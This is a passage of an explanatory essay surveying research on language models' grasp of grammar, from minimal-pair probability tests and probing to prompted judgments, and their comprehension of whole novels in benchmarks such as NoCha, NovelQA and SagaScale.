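A model may have seen agreement billions of times, but phrases such as "let alone" are much rarer, occurring about four times per million tokens in one large training corpus. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", which all join two things that differ in degree.

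The tests of form used contrasts such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and the faulty "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". Even the smallest models did well.

Scivetti and colleagues also tested whether models pick up the meaning of "let alone". After the correct sentence, a reader should expect "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and be surprised by the version with "harder". But a model could prefer "easier" just because it has read a lot about rocks, so the researchers replaced "let alone" with "or", which implies nothing about difficulty, and measured the preference again. Suppose that "harder" has 3 bits more surprisal than "easier" after the "let alone" sentence, and 1 bit more after the "or" sentence (invented figures). The phrase itself adds 2 bits, so the model passes. If the two differences were equal, the model would fail,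 even if it strongly preferred "easier".

Below about 400 million parameters, nearly every model scored at or below chance on the tests of meaning. Above that size, most did better than chance, and a few scored over 90%. Models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears learned the form but failed every test of meaning. Pythia-12b, the largest of three models that the researchers followed through training, mastered form early and meaning much later. The tests of form and meaning also differ in other ways, so the delay doesn't measure exactly how much harder meaning is. But it does show that a model can use a phrase correctly well before it can draw the inference the phrase conveys.

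### Chomsky's objection

All these tests treat a higher probability as a sign of grammaticality. Noam Chomsky argued in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that the two are different. Nobody had reason to expect either "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words backwards, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", yet English speakers accept the first as grammatical and hear the second as a jumble. Chomsky predicted that ranking strings of words by how closely they resemble English statistically would leave "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

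Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, has applied the argument to language models. In 2023 he called the distinction between likely and grammatical "entirely foreign" to such models, a phrase quoted in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). Katzir and three colleagues set out the case more fully in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026). People recognize that some sentences are correct but unlikely. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is almost impossible to follow, but it obeys the rules. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. People also recognize that some sentences are likely but wrong, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", a mistake that speakers do make. Katzir and his colleagues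 argue that a language model's output measures only likelihood, and that nothing in it corresponds to correctness.

Other critics, led by the linguist Evelina Leivada, object to testing models on pairs of sentences. People can judge a sentence on its own. If a model knew grammar, they argue, some level of probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and a tester should not need to supply a matching partner.

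### Why pairs separate and single sentences do not

Hu and colleagues accept Chomsky's prediction and explain it. On their account, a sentence in a body of text is the result of two things. Somebody had a message to express, and that person either followed the grammar or slipped. Slips are rare. After some simplifying assumptions, this gives:

log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(faulty sentence) ≈ log P(message) − cost of the slip

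The two sentences in a good minimal pair express the same message, so the difference between their log probabilities reflects only the grammatical error. When the sentences express different messages, the difference in probability between the messages can easily be larger than the effect of the error.

An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one that describes something less likely. To use invented figures, if "The moon emerges" has a probability of one in a million and a grammatical error divides that by a thousand, "The moon emerge" has a probability of one in a billion. "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but its probability might be only one in ten billion because our sky has one moon. "The moon emerge" would then be a thousand times less probable than its correct version but ten times more probable than "The moons emerge". GPT-2 actually ranks "The moon emerge"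 above "The moons emerge".

A fixed cut-off of the kind Leivada asks for can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in any model that gives every string some probability. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1. If an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion, no more than a billion sentences can be at least that probable. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than the ungrammatical one.

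Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2, Llama-3-70B and two models for Chinese. The probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend mainly on the message. The further apart people rated the two sentences, the more the models' probabilities tended to differ. In English, this link was weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning, which the theory also predicts, but this pattern was not clear in the Chinese data.

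The models got about 80% of the pairs right. Hu and colleagues then pooled all the English sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This happened at most 75% of the time with corrections for sentence length and word frequency, and less often without them.

A model would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly whether it knew the grammar perfectly or not at all, so poor separation doesn't show whether a model knows it. The evidence for this knowledge comes from the sentence pairs, although the models got about one in five of those wrong.

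### A signal inside the model

The other way to answer Katzir is to look for a sign of correctness somewhere other than in the output. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, took the list that belongs to the final full stop or question mark, from the last layer of 25 open models. They then applied a mass-mean probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is:

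1. Collect the lists for many sentences whose status is known, and subtract the overall average from each.
2. Average the lists of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and those of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀).
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, θ = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. For a new sentence with the list x, multiply x by θ entry by entry and add up the results. If the sum is above zero, classify the sentence as grammatical.

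Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. The difference, θ, is then (2, 1). A new sentence at (0.5, −0.2) gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Because the result is positive, the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical, without comparing it to a partner sentence. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

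Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from linguists' articles and a textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. They counted a set as a success if the probe did significantly better, by at least five points, than probes fitted to the same sentences with shuffled labels. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, succeeded on nine sets (13.4%). Qwen3-14B, which has a thousand times as many parameters, succeeded on 63 (94.0%).

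The probe might have been detecting probability rather than grammaticality. To test this, Li and Kim refitted it with unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. If it had been detecting probability, its accuracy should have collapsed, but it fell by about three points at worst. Implausible sentences lowered accuracy by about one point on average. The signal was absent just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical and present from that word on. A direction fitted to one kind of error usually worked on other kinds. In Llama models, a direction fitted to English worked almost as well on the other five languages tested as directions fitted to those languages. This happened far less often in two of the other models.

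These results count against the claim that language models have no notion of correctness. Ziv and colleagues allow that research on the inner workings of models might uncover such a notion, and these results may be evidence of one. But even in the five models where the signal was strongest, successful probes classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly, when guessing would get half. Li and Kim also haven't shown that the models use this direction when they predict words. The training text may have included grammar lessons and linguistics papers, from which a model could have learned that people label sentences as right or wrong.

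### What this leaves open about children

Chomsky's larger claim was that children must be born with some of the structure of grammar, because they settle on rules for which they seem to hear almost no evidence. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. For example, most English speakers reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?", though they accept it without "that" and also accept "Who did you say that Sue loves?". A collection of 11,308 utterances that adults addressed to children contained two questions or similar sentences of the accepted type with "that" and none of the rejected type. A child who went by frequency alone would have little reason to treat the two types differently.

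The argument would be weaker if a language model without built-in grammar learned such rules from as many words as a child hears. Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on this rule and two others. At 30,000 words a day, the smallest training text equalled ten months of a child's experience, GPT-2's equalled 730 years, and LLaMA-3.2-3b's equalled more than 800,000 years. One of the other rules concerns sentences with two gaps, such as "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. Filling only the second gap, as in "is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. On all three rules, every model except LLaMA usually gave the ungrammatical version the higher probability.

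By the reasoning of Hu and colleagues, this test may make models look worse at grammar than they are, because its pairs are loosely matched. It compares the probability of "soon" with that of "you" after the same words, and "you" is far more common after "annoy". Still, the small models' results don't support the idea that a child could learn these rules from word patterns alone. LLaMA's success shows that a model can learn to favour the right versions from text, but only from more words than any child will ever hear.

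Ziv and colleagues also asked whether models learn real languages more easily than unnatural ones. If so, that might explain why no human language has a rule like reversing the second half of each sentence. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than scrambled versions of it. But when Ziv and colleagues trained a model on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew and on altered versions of each, the altered version was sometimes easier to learn.

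These results don't settle whether children are born with grammar. Eight failures or successes by particular networks don't cover every possible learner without built-in grammar, and Ziv and colleagues complain that nobody has yet specified the learner that the models are supposed to represent. Scivetti and colleagues point out that children also learn from more than text, since they learn language among other people, for a purpose, while seeing and handling the things that words describe. A text-only model that fails after training on as many words as a child hears may lack that experience, an inborn grammar, or both.

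## Can models say whether a sentence is correct when asked?

The best language models of 2026 find nearly all ordinary grammatical errors when asked to check a sentence. The models of 2022 and early 2023 did little better than guessing, and linguists disagreed about what that failure meant. Even the strongest models tested by mid-2026 misjudged about a third of the sentences that professional linguists had written to fool language models.

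### Eighty sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Two were versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3 for short, and the third was the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 80 test sentences covered eight grammar topics, with five correct and five incorrect sentences on each. The researchers asked each model about each sentence ten times, collecting 2,400 answers in total.

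Only 57.2% of the answers were right, and 74.7% of all answers were "yes". Davinci3 had the strongest bias, with 89.1% "yes" answers. It accepted about 95% of the correct sentences, but also more than 80% of the incorrect ones. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers about a sentence contradicted the rest. Some of this inconsistency arises because, at ordinary settings, the program picks tokens partly at random.

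Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences more accurately and more consistently than the models. Dentella and colleagues concluded that linguists had no reason to adopt the models, at that stage of their development, as theories of human language.

### The same sentences, tested differently

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 80 sentences. They first turned each sentence into a minimal pair and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two versions. On seven of the eight topics, the models always or nearly always gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

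The exception was center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog. A shortened example from the test is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb for the athlete, such as "won" after "hired", but readers easily lose count of the verbs and miss the error. People had judged only 47.1% of the center-embedding sentences correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

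Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. The test counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as incorrect, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of this kind. Some accepted "themselves" for a single person, which many English speakers now use. Participants who disagree with such labels may speak a slightly different variety of English.

Finally, the models and the people had received slightly different instructions. The models could answer in any form, while people had to press C for correct or N for not correct. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions people had received, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, so the wording had caused much of the bias but not the low accuracy. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, matched the labels more often than people did.

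Leivada, Günther and Dentella stood by their findings, pointing out that even the best probability cut-off for single sentences classified only 60% of them correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. This argument is weak because a cut-off would fail even for a model with perfect grammar, as Hu and colleagues showed in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

Their other objections are better. One model had answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and the retest counted the final C as "correct". If such answers count as errors, people do better than both versions of GPT-3, as the first study had found. Leivada and her colleagues accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better. But the test sentences had been online, and people had discussed them on social media, before anyone tested those two models. GPT-4 may therefore have beaten people partly because the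 sentences were in its training data. Only tests with other sentences could show whether this was the case.

### Using a rule and reporting on it

A small child can say "the keys are on the table" without being able to explain what is wrong with "the keys is". Answering a question about grammar also requires understanding the question, knowing what "grammatically correct" means and giving the answer in the form requested. Adults do all this so easily that linguists can treat their answers as evidence of the rules they follow. A model could give a wrong answer because it failed at any of these steps.

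In *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), Roni Katzir asked GPT-4 to choose between two sentences. GPT-4 chose "The person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed arrived" (slightly shortened here) and called it clearer. The sentence is ungrammatical because "Ed" follows "talk to", where there should be a gap standing for the person who arrived. Katzir offered such exchanges only as illustrations, but other researchers were drawing conclusions from answers of this kind.

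*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether such answers are reliable. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "are" and "is", or put the same words inside a question about which word is likely to come next. If a model reported its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities. In six models from Google and OpenAI, the probabilities differed. Direct measurement usually gave results at least as good as questioning did, and the two methods differed more as the question became less like plain prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the rule.

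Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the comparison to 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They used about a thousand minimal pairs and eight ways of asking. Most models were accurate by both methods, but the methods often went wrong on different pairs. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25:

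κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each method is right about 90% of the pairs and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A kappa of 0.25 means they actually agree on 86.5%, which is not much more.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities in particular. They compared each model with similar ones, including models of the same design trained from a different random starting point. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of such a near-copy. Its answers about grammar therefore don't seem to come from direct access to its own predictions.

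This separate ability improves with size. Song and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by comparing probabilities than when asked directly, while larger models did better when asked. So questions underestimate the grammatical ability of the smaller models, but may not underestimate that of the largest.

### The gap in newer models and other languages

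*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the comparison in 101 languages, with sentence pairs that test agreement. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the chat version of each model got right, averaged over the languages. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | By probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
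| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Chen and Jumelet call the difference between the columns the "inarticulate gap", meaning knowledge that shows in a model's probabilities but not in its answers. The gap is 22 points for Llama 3.1 and 2 points for Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 scores higher by its answers than by its probabilities, partly because its probabilities got worse with chat training. The version without chat training scored 85.6% by probability, nearly ten points more than the chat version. Chat training can evidently distort the probabilities that linguists have relied on.

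All six models are small or medium-sized, and Chen and Jumelet switched off written reasoning in those that offer it. They gave every language equal weight, including 36 with almost no text online, on which even the best model scored below 70% on the probability measure. The averages therefore understate how well the same models do in English.

### Pairs from linguists' own articles

Linguists often support an argument by contrasting two sentences, one of which they mark as unacceptable. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, took 148 such contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, with eight sentence pairs for each. They gave each pair to each of five models 50 times and asked it to choose the better sentence. In an earlier study, 307 English speakers chose the linguists' preferred sentence about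 93% of the time.

Most of the models did better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to 100% in most categories, and GPT-3.5 was the least consistent. Changing the instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a linguist or an ordinary participant, made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS beat people even on islands, where GPT-2 had been weak. Binding, the rules for who "himself" can refer to, was still the hardest category for the models.

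The models had to choose one of two sentences, so a tendency to accept too much can't explain their high scores, although Liu and Reiter suggest it does. Contamination is a more serious worry, because the sentences come from articles published between 2001 and 2010, and a model trained on those articles may have seen which sentence the author marked as bad. The scores also measure agreement with linguists, whose judgments ordinary speakers don't always share.

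### Ordinary errors and hard ones

The leading models now perform almost equally well on everyday mistakes in English. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of whether models could replace language teachers, GPT-5 scored 39 out of 39 on the grammar of 15 sentences. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models each scored 38. The misses were defensible, such as "The researcher" in place of "A researcher".

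*M-GATE*, by Tomáš Burkert, Angelika Peljak-Łapińska and David Zelený, looked for errors that models still miss. It tested 53 models in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences and tested each one on five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five models misjudged it, and the linguists earned money only for sentences that qualified. The other two linguists then checked each sentence and rejected about one in six. *M-GATE* used the hardest 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences that remained in each language.

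In an example from outside the scored set, three of the five models accepted a Finnish sentence about going to Thailand that has "Thaimaaseen" where the standard language requires "Thaimaahan". The English sentences test points such as the subjunctive in "it is important that he go".

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a model's verdicts with the right answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

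TP is the number of bad sentences the model flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of good sentences it passes, and FP is the number it flags. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

If a model flags 20 of the 50 bad sentences and 5 of the 50 good ones, it judges 65 of the 100 sentences correctly. TP is 20, FN is 30, FP is 5 and TN is 45. The top of the fraction is 20 × 45 − 5 × 30 = 750, and the bottom is the square root of 25 × 50 × 50 × 75, or about 2,165. The correlation is therefore about 0.35.

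The best score in *M-GATE* was only slightly higher, at 0.36. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both achieved it, judging about 68% of the sentences correctly. They made different mistakes from the cautious model in the example. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, caught 78% of the bad sentences but also flagged 42% of the good ones. The median model scored −0.02, and on average models caught only 44% of the errors.

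These scores are low largely because of how the builders chose the sentences. Even a model that judges 95% of all sentences correctly would get every answer wrong on a test made up only of sentences it had misjudged. M-GATE's selection was less extreme, because the five models used to choose sentences did not include the strongest ones. But models tend to share mistakes, and Qwen 3-235B, which was not among the five, scored −0.34, much worse than guessing.

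The builders also tested the models on sentences that the linguists had approved but nobody had selected for difficulty. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.94 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.90. Models can thus detect most errors in the languages tested, but a determined linguist can find sentences they misjudge.

Nobody has measured how well ordinary native speakers would do on the hard sentences. Native speakers make many of the same errors, such as the Finnish "Thaimaaseen", and the labels follow official standards. The test therefore measures knowledge of the approved written language as well as grammar in the linguist's sense. The test's builders work for TrainAI, part of the language-services company RWS, which has a commercial interest in showing that models still need human linguists, but they did publish the check that makes their headline result look less dramatic.

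Written reasoning helped most models on this test, but not all. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 at its highest reasoning setting, while Mistral Small 4's score fell by 0.28 with reasoning.

### Explaining how a sentence works

The sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people can't usefully talk to John. Without the final "to", it would mean that John himself won't talk. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well confuse the two meanings, because such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax".

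In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that they had never checked. He tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which interpreted it correctly. This refutes the example but not the broader claim that models can't explain syntax, since understanding a sentence doesn't require being able to analyse it.

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes tested the broader claim in *Large linguistic models* (2023), and by 2025 they had added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to their comparison. They asked four models to draw tree diagrams, which linguists use to show how words group into phrases. For example, "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed, in which case "her cast" is a phrase, or that she wanted a woman expelled, in which case "cast out" belongs together. A correct answer needs a different tree for each meaning. They wrote 30 new sentences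 for each task so that no model could have memorized the analysis. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the trees, and the table shows the share that at least two of them judged correct.

| What the tree had to show | o1 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| A phrase inside another of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
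| A word or phrase moved from its original position | 93% | 20–27% |

The sentences in the last row included a type closely related to Chomsky's example, such as "John is easy to please", where John is the person being pleased. The graders checked only the feature under test, so a tree could pass despite mistakes elsewhere. Even so, o1's results contradict the claim that language models can't explain syntax, at least for a model that writes out its reasoning first, although the older models' results largely support that claim.

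Beguš and colleagues also asked the models to extend sentences. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", o1 added a clause by changing "the prose Nietzsche wrote" to "the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote". The resulting sentence is almost unreadable, but each of its four subjects has its own verb, in the right order. It is a correct example of center embedding, the construction on which people in the 2023 study did worse than chance.

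## Can models follow a whole novel?

In 2024, the best language models fell far short of human readers on questions about whole novels. By mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about 80% of a difficult set of questions, and it did as well on very long books as on shorter ones. Most published scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they don't show what late-2026 models can do.

### Why finding one sentence is not enough

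Developers often test models on long inputs with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. For example, a tester could put "The code for the blue locker is 4172" in the middle of *Pride and Prejudice* and ask for the code. A model can find the answer by looking for the word "locker", without knowing who Elizabeth Bennet is. It can't explain why Elizabeth changes her mind about Darcy by finding one sentence, because the evidence is spread over many chapters and some of what she hears early on is false.

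Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, compared the two kinds of test. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle every time in texts of 128,000 tokens. It scored 40.2% on their own test, NoCha, where guessing would give 25%. Command R, an open model, found 98% of the needles but did no better than guessing on NoCha.

The sentence planted in a needle test is easy to find partly because it is unrelated to the text around it. Some NoCha questions can also be answered from one or two sentences of the novel, but the six commercial models that Karpinska and colleagues tested averaged only 59.8% on those questions.

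### True and false claims about new books

NoCha consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all novels, with an average length of 127,000 tokens. Sixty-three of the books came out in 2023 or 2024. Twenty-three people picked books they had read and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same point in the story. In about 30% of the pairs, a model wrote one of the claims. The model being tested gets the whole book with one claim at a time, explains its reasoning, and answers "true" or "false". It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

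One pair concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a mystery set in an invented world, in which a "reagents key" turns up in a wooden chest belonging to Rona. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skill, can't work out what kind of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is really the cure for a poison. One model correctly rejected the false claim but got no credit for the pair because it also rejected the true one. Its stated reason was that the key had not come from Rona's chest, a detail it had not disputed in its other answer.

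Scoring by pairs makes the numbers look low because a model must judge both claims correctly. A model that guesses gets, on average, half of the claims right and a quarter of the pairs. A model that judges 80% of claims correctly gets about 64% of the pairs right (0.8 × 0.8), if its errors on the two claims are independent. The table shows the percentage of claims and pairs that some of the models judged correctly.

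| Model | True claims | False claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 |
| Command R | 74.4 | 44.3 | 22.5 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

If its errors had been independent, GPT-4o would have got 58.8% of the pairs right, slightly more than it did. The shortfall is larger for models that lean towards one answer. A model that always answers "true" judges half the claims correctly but gets no pairs right. This could explain why all the open models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

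Karpinska and colleagues had new readers judge 152 claims about six of the books. The readers gave the intended answer for 148 of them, or 97.4%, while GPT-4o scored 76.7% on single claims. The 152 claims formed 76 pairs, and four errors can make at most four pairs wrong, so the readers got at least 94.7% of the pairs right, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o.

### How much of the book a claim needs

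For 121 of the pairs, readers also noted how much of the book one needs to judge each pair. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a single longer passage was enough for 39.7%. The other 47.9% depended on information from across the book. The commercial models got 41.6% of these right, compared with 47.6% of the pairs that needed a single longer passage.

Still, a model could do fairly well on NoCha without the whole book. Karpinska and colleagues used a keyword search to find the 50 excerpts that best matched each claim, on average 17% of the book, and gave GPT-4o only those. It got 49.7% of the pairs right, more than any other model did with the full text, even though the excerpts were in order of relevance instead of story order. It got 73.3% of the pairs that needed a sentence or two, but only 41.4% of those that needed the whole book.

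The story's setting also made a difference. The commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which takes place in an altered or invented world. A model can fill gaps in a historical novel with what it knows about the real past, but it has to learn from a fantasy novel itself who can do magic and what a reagents key is. The speculative books were also longer, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better on the historical novels than on the shorter contemporary ones.

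The models sometimes gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts, which a test that counts only verdicts would miss. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for seven books they knew. Among explanations for correct verdicts, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained errors. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about which brother a killer called to get rid of a body, but supported its verdict with a sentence about a choking that appears nowhere in the novel.

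Karpinska and colleagues planned from the start to keep updating the NoCha leaderboard and adding new books. In November 2024 they added 164 pairs from 13 more books and tested them on models that had beaten guessing on the original set. Small open models have also improved. No open model had beaten guessing in mid-2024, but in *CLIPPER* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to check claims about books, and it got 32.2% of the NoCha pairs right. GPT-4o's score of 55.8% also dates from mid-2024 and does not show a limit on models released since.

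### Questions about longer books

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used books averaging more than 200,000 tokens, longer than NoCha's. Students of English literature and other keen readers wrote 2,305 questions about 89 novels they knew well. About a third of the questions require combining evidence from several places, and about a fifth depend on a small detail. The models answered each question twice, once in their own words and once by choosing from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

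| | Own words | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4 | 46.9 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | 32.4 | 49.2 |

The scores with four options overstate the models' ability. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had known 62.3% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored 71.7%. It scored 77.9%, so seeing the options must have helped it in other ways, perhaps by letting it rule some out. Answering in its own words is closer to what a model would have to do in Marcus's task about novels.

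Some questions in NovelQA don't test comprehension. A fifth of all the questions ask how often something happens. Karpinska and colleagues cite the example "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" A reader can follow a novel well without knowing the answer to such a question. Wang and colleagues also removed any question whose answer was a matter of opinion, which makes the marking fair but excludes much of what people discuss after reading a novel.

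GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and the Llama models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, too small for the average book in the test, which explains some of their failures. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still use the questions. *Storyline Trees* (2026), for instance, uses them to test a way of indexing long stories with Qwen3 models.

### When the model already knows the book

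Sixty-five of the 89 novels in NovelQA are out of copyright and free online. A model has probably been trained on these books, along with study guides, reviews and essays about them. When someone gives it a copy of *The Great Gatsby* and asks who was driving the car that killed Myrtle Wilson, it can answer "Daisy" without using the copy.

Models can reproduce some books almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting about 97% of *The Great Gatsby*, 95% of *1984* and 94% of *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 2% of *Beloved* and almost none of *Catch-22*. Gemini 2.5 Pro yielded only 6% of *1984*. A tester therefore can't tell from a book's fame how much of its text a particular model has stored. A model that can't recite *Catch-22* may still have learned the plot from the many summaries, so a low figure doesn't show that a book is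 unfamiliar to the model.

The most direct remedy is to test models on books published after their training text was collected, as NoCha mostly does. Only 63 of its 1,001 pairs concern classics (four books, including *The Great Gatsby*), so prior knowledge of those books could have added only about six points to a score on the full set. But a 2024 novel and its reviews may well be in the training text of a 2026 model. If such a model did well on the original NoCha pairs, one would have to ask whether the books were in its training text.

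An earlier benchmark, ∞Bench, tried the seemingly easier solution of changing the characters' names in old novels, but it did not work well. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered books, it recognized the originals and pointed out which names had changed. Changing the events would be a stronger control. If the supplied copy of *The Great Gatsby* had Jordan Baker at the wheel, a model that said Daisy was driving would be relying on its memory of the original.

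Testers can also ask the questions without supplying the book, as Wang and colleagues did with NovelQA. This closed-book test can reveal contamination but can't rule it out. A poor score is supposed to show that the model wasn't relying on memory when it had the text, but Karpinska and colleagues object that memory too weak to produce an answer unaided can still help a model recognize the right passage.

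### Removing the questions that memory can answer

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, turned the closed-book test into a filter. They took 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, each with a Wikipedia page or its Chinese equivalent, Baidu Baike. The procedure was as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, received sections of the encyclopedia page and matching passages from the book, and wrote questions with answers. Because the page summarizes the plot, the model could write questions that it would have struggled to answer from the book alone.
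2. A second model searched the web and kept only the questions whose answers it could confirm.
3. A further check removed questions on subjects that hardly appear in web searches.
4. Four leading models tried each question without the book. If any of them got it right, Du and colleagues threw the question out.

They started with 11,584 questions and kept 1,124. Most of the rejected questions failed the last check because at least one model could answer them without the book. On the questions they kept, no model scored above 11.7% without the book.

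With the whole book in its context window, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.1% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell on longer books for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed level up to a million tokens, about eight times the length of an average NoCha book. The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found faults in five, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%.

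Claude Opus 4 scored 13.9% when given the whole book, because Du and colleagues counted every book that didn't fit in its 200,000-token context window as a failure. When it could search the book in several rounds instead, it scored 64.8%, the best result for that method. The models with room for a whole novel did better reading it straight through than searching it, except for the small GPT-4.1 mini, which did about equally well with both methods.

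These results are the best evidence that a model can use the full text of a novel, but they leave some doubt. The novels are not new, so the objection about faint memories applies. The questions come from encyclopedia summaries, which cover the main events and leave out most of what a novel only implies. There is also no human score to compare the results with.

### Plot, whereabouts and elapsed time

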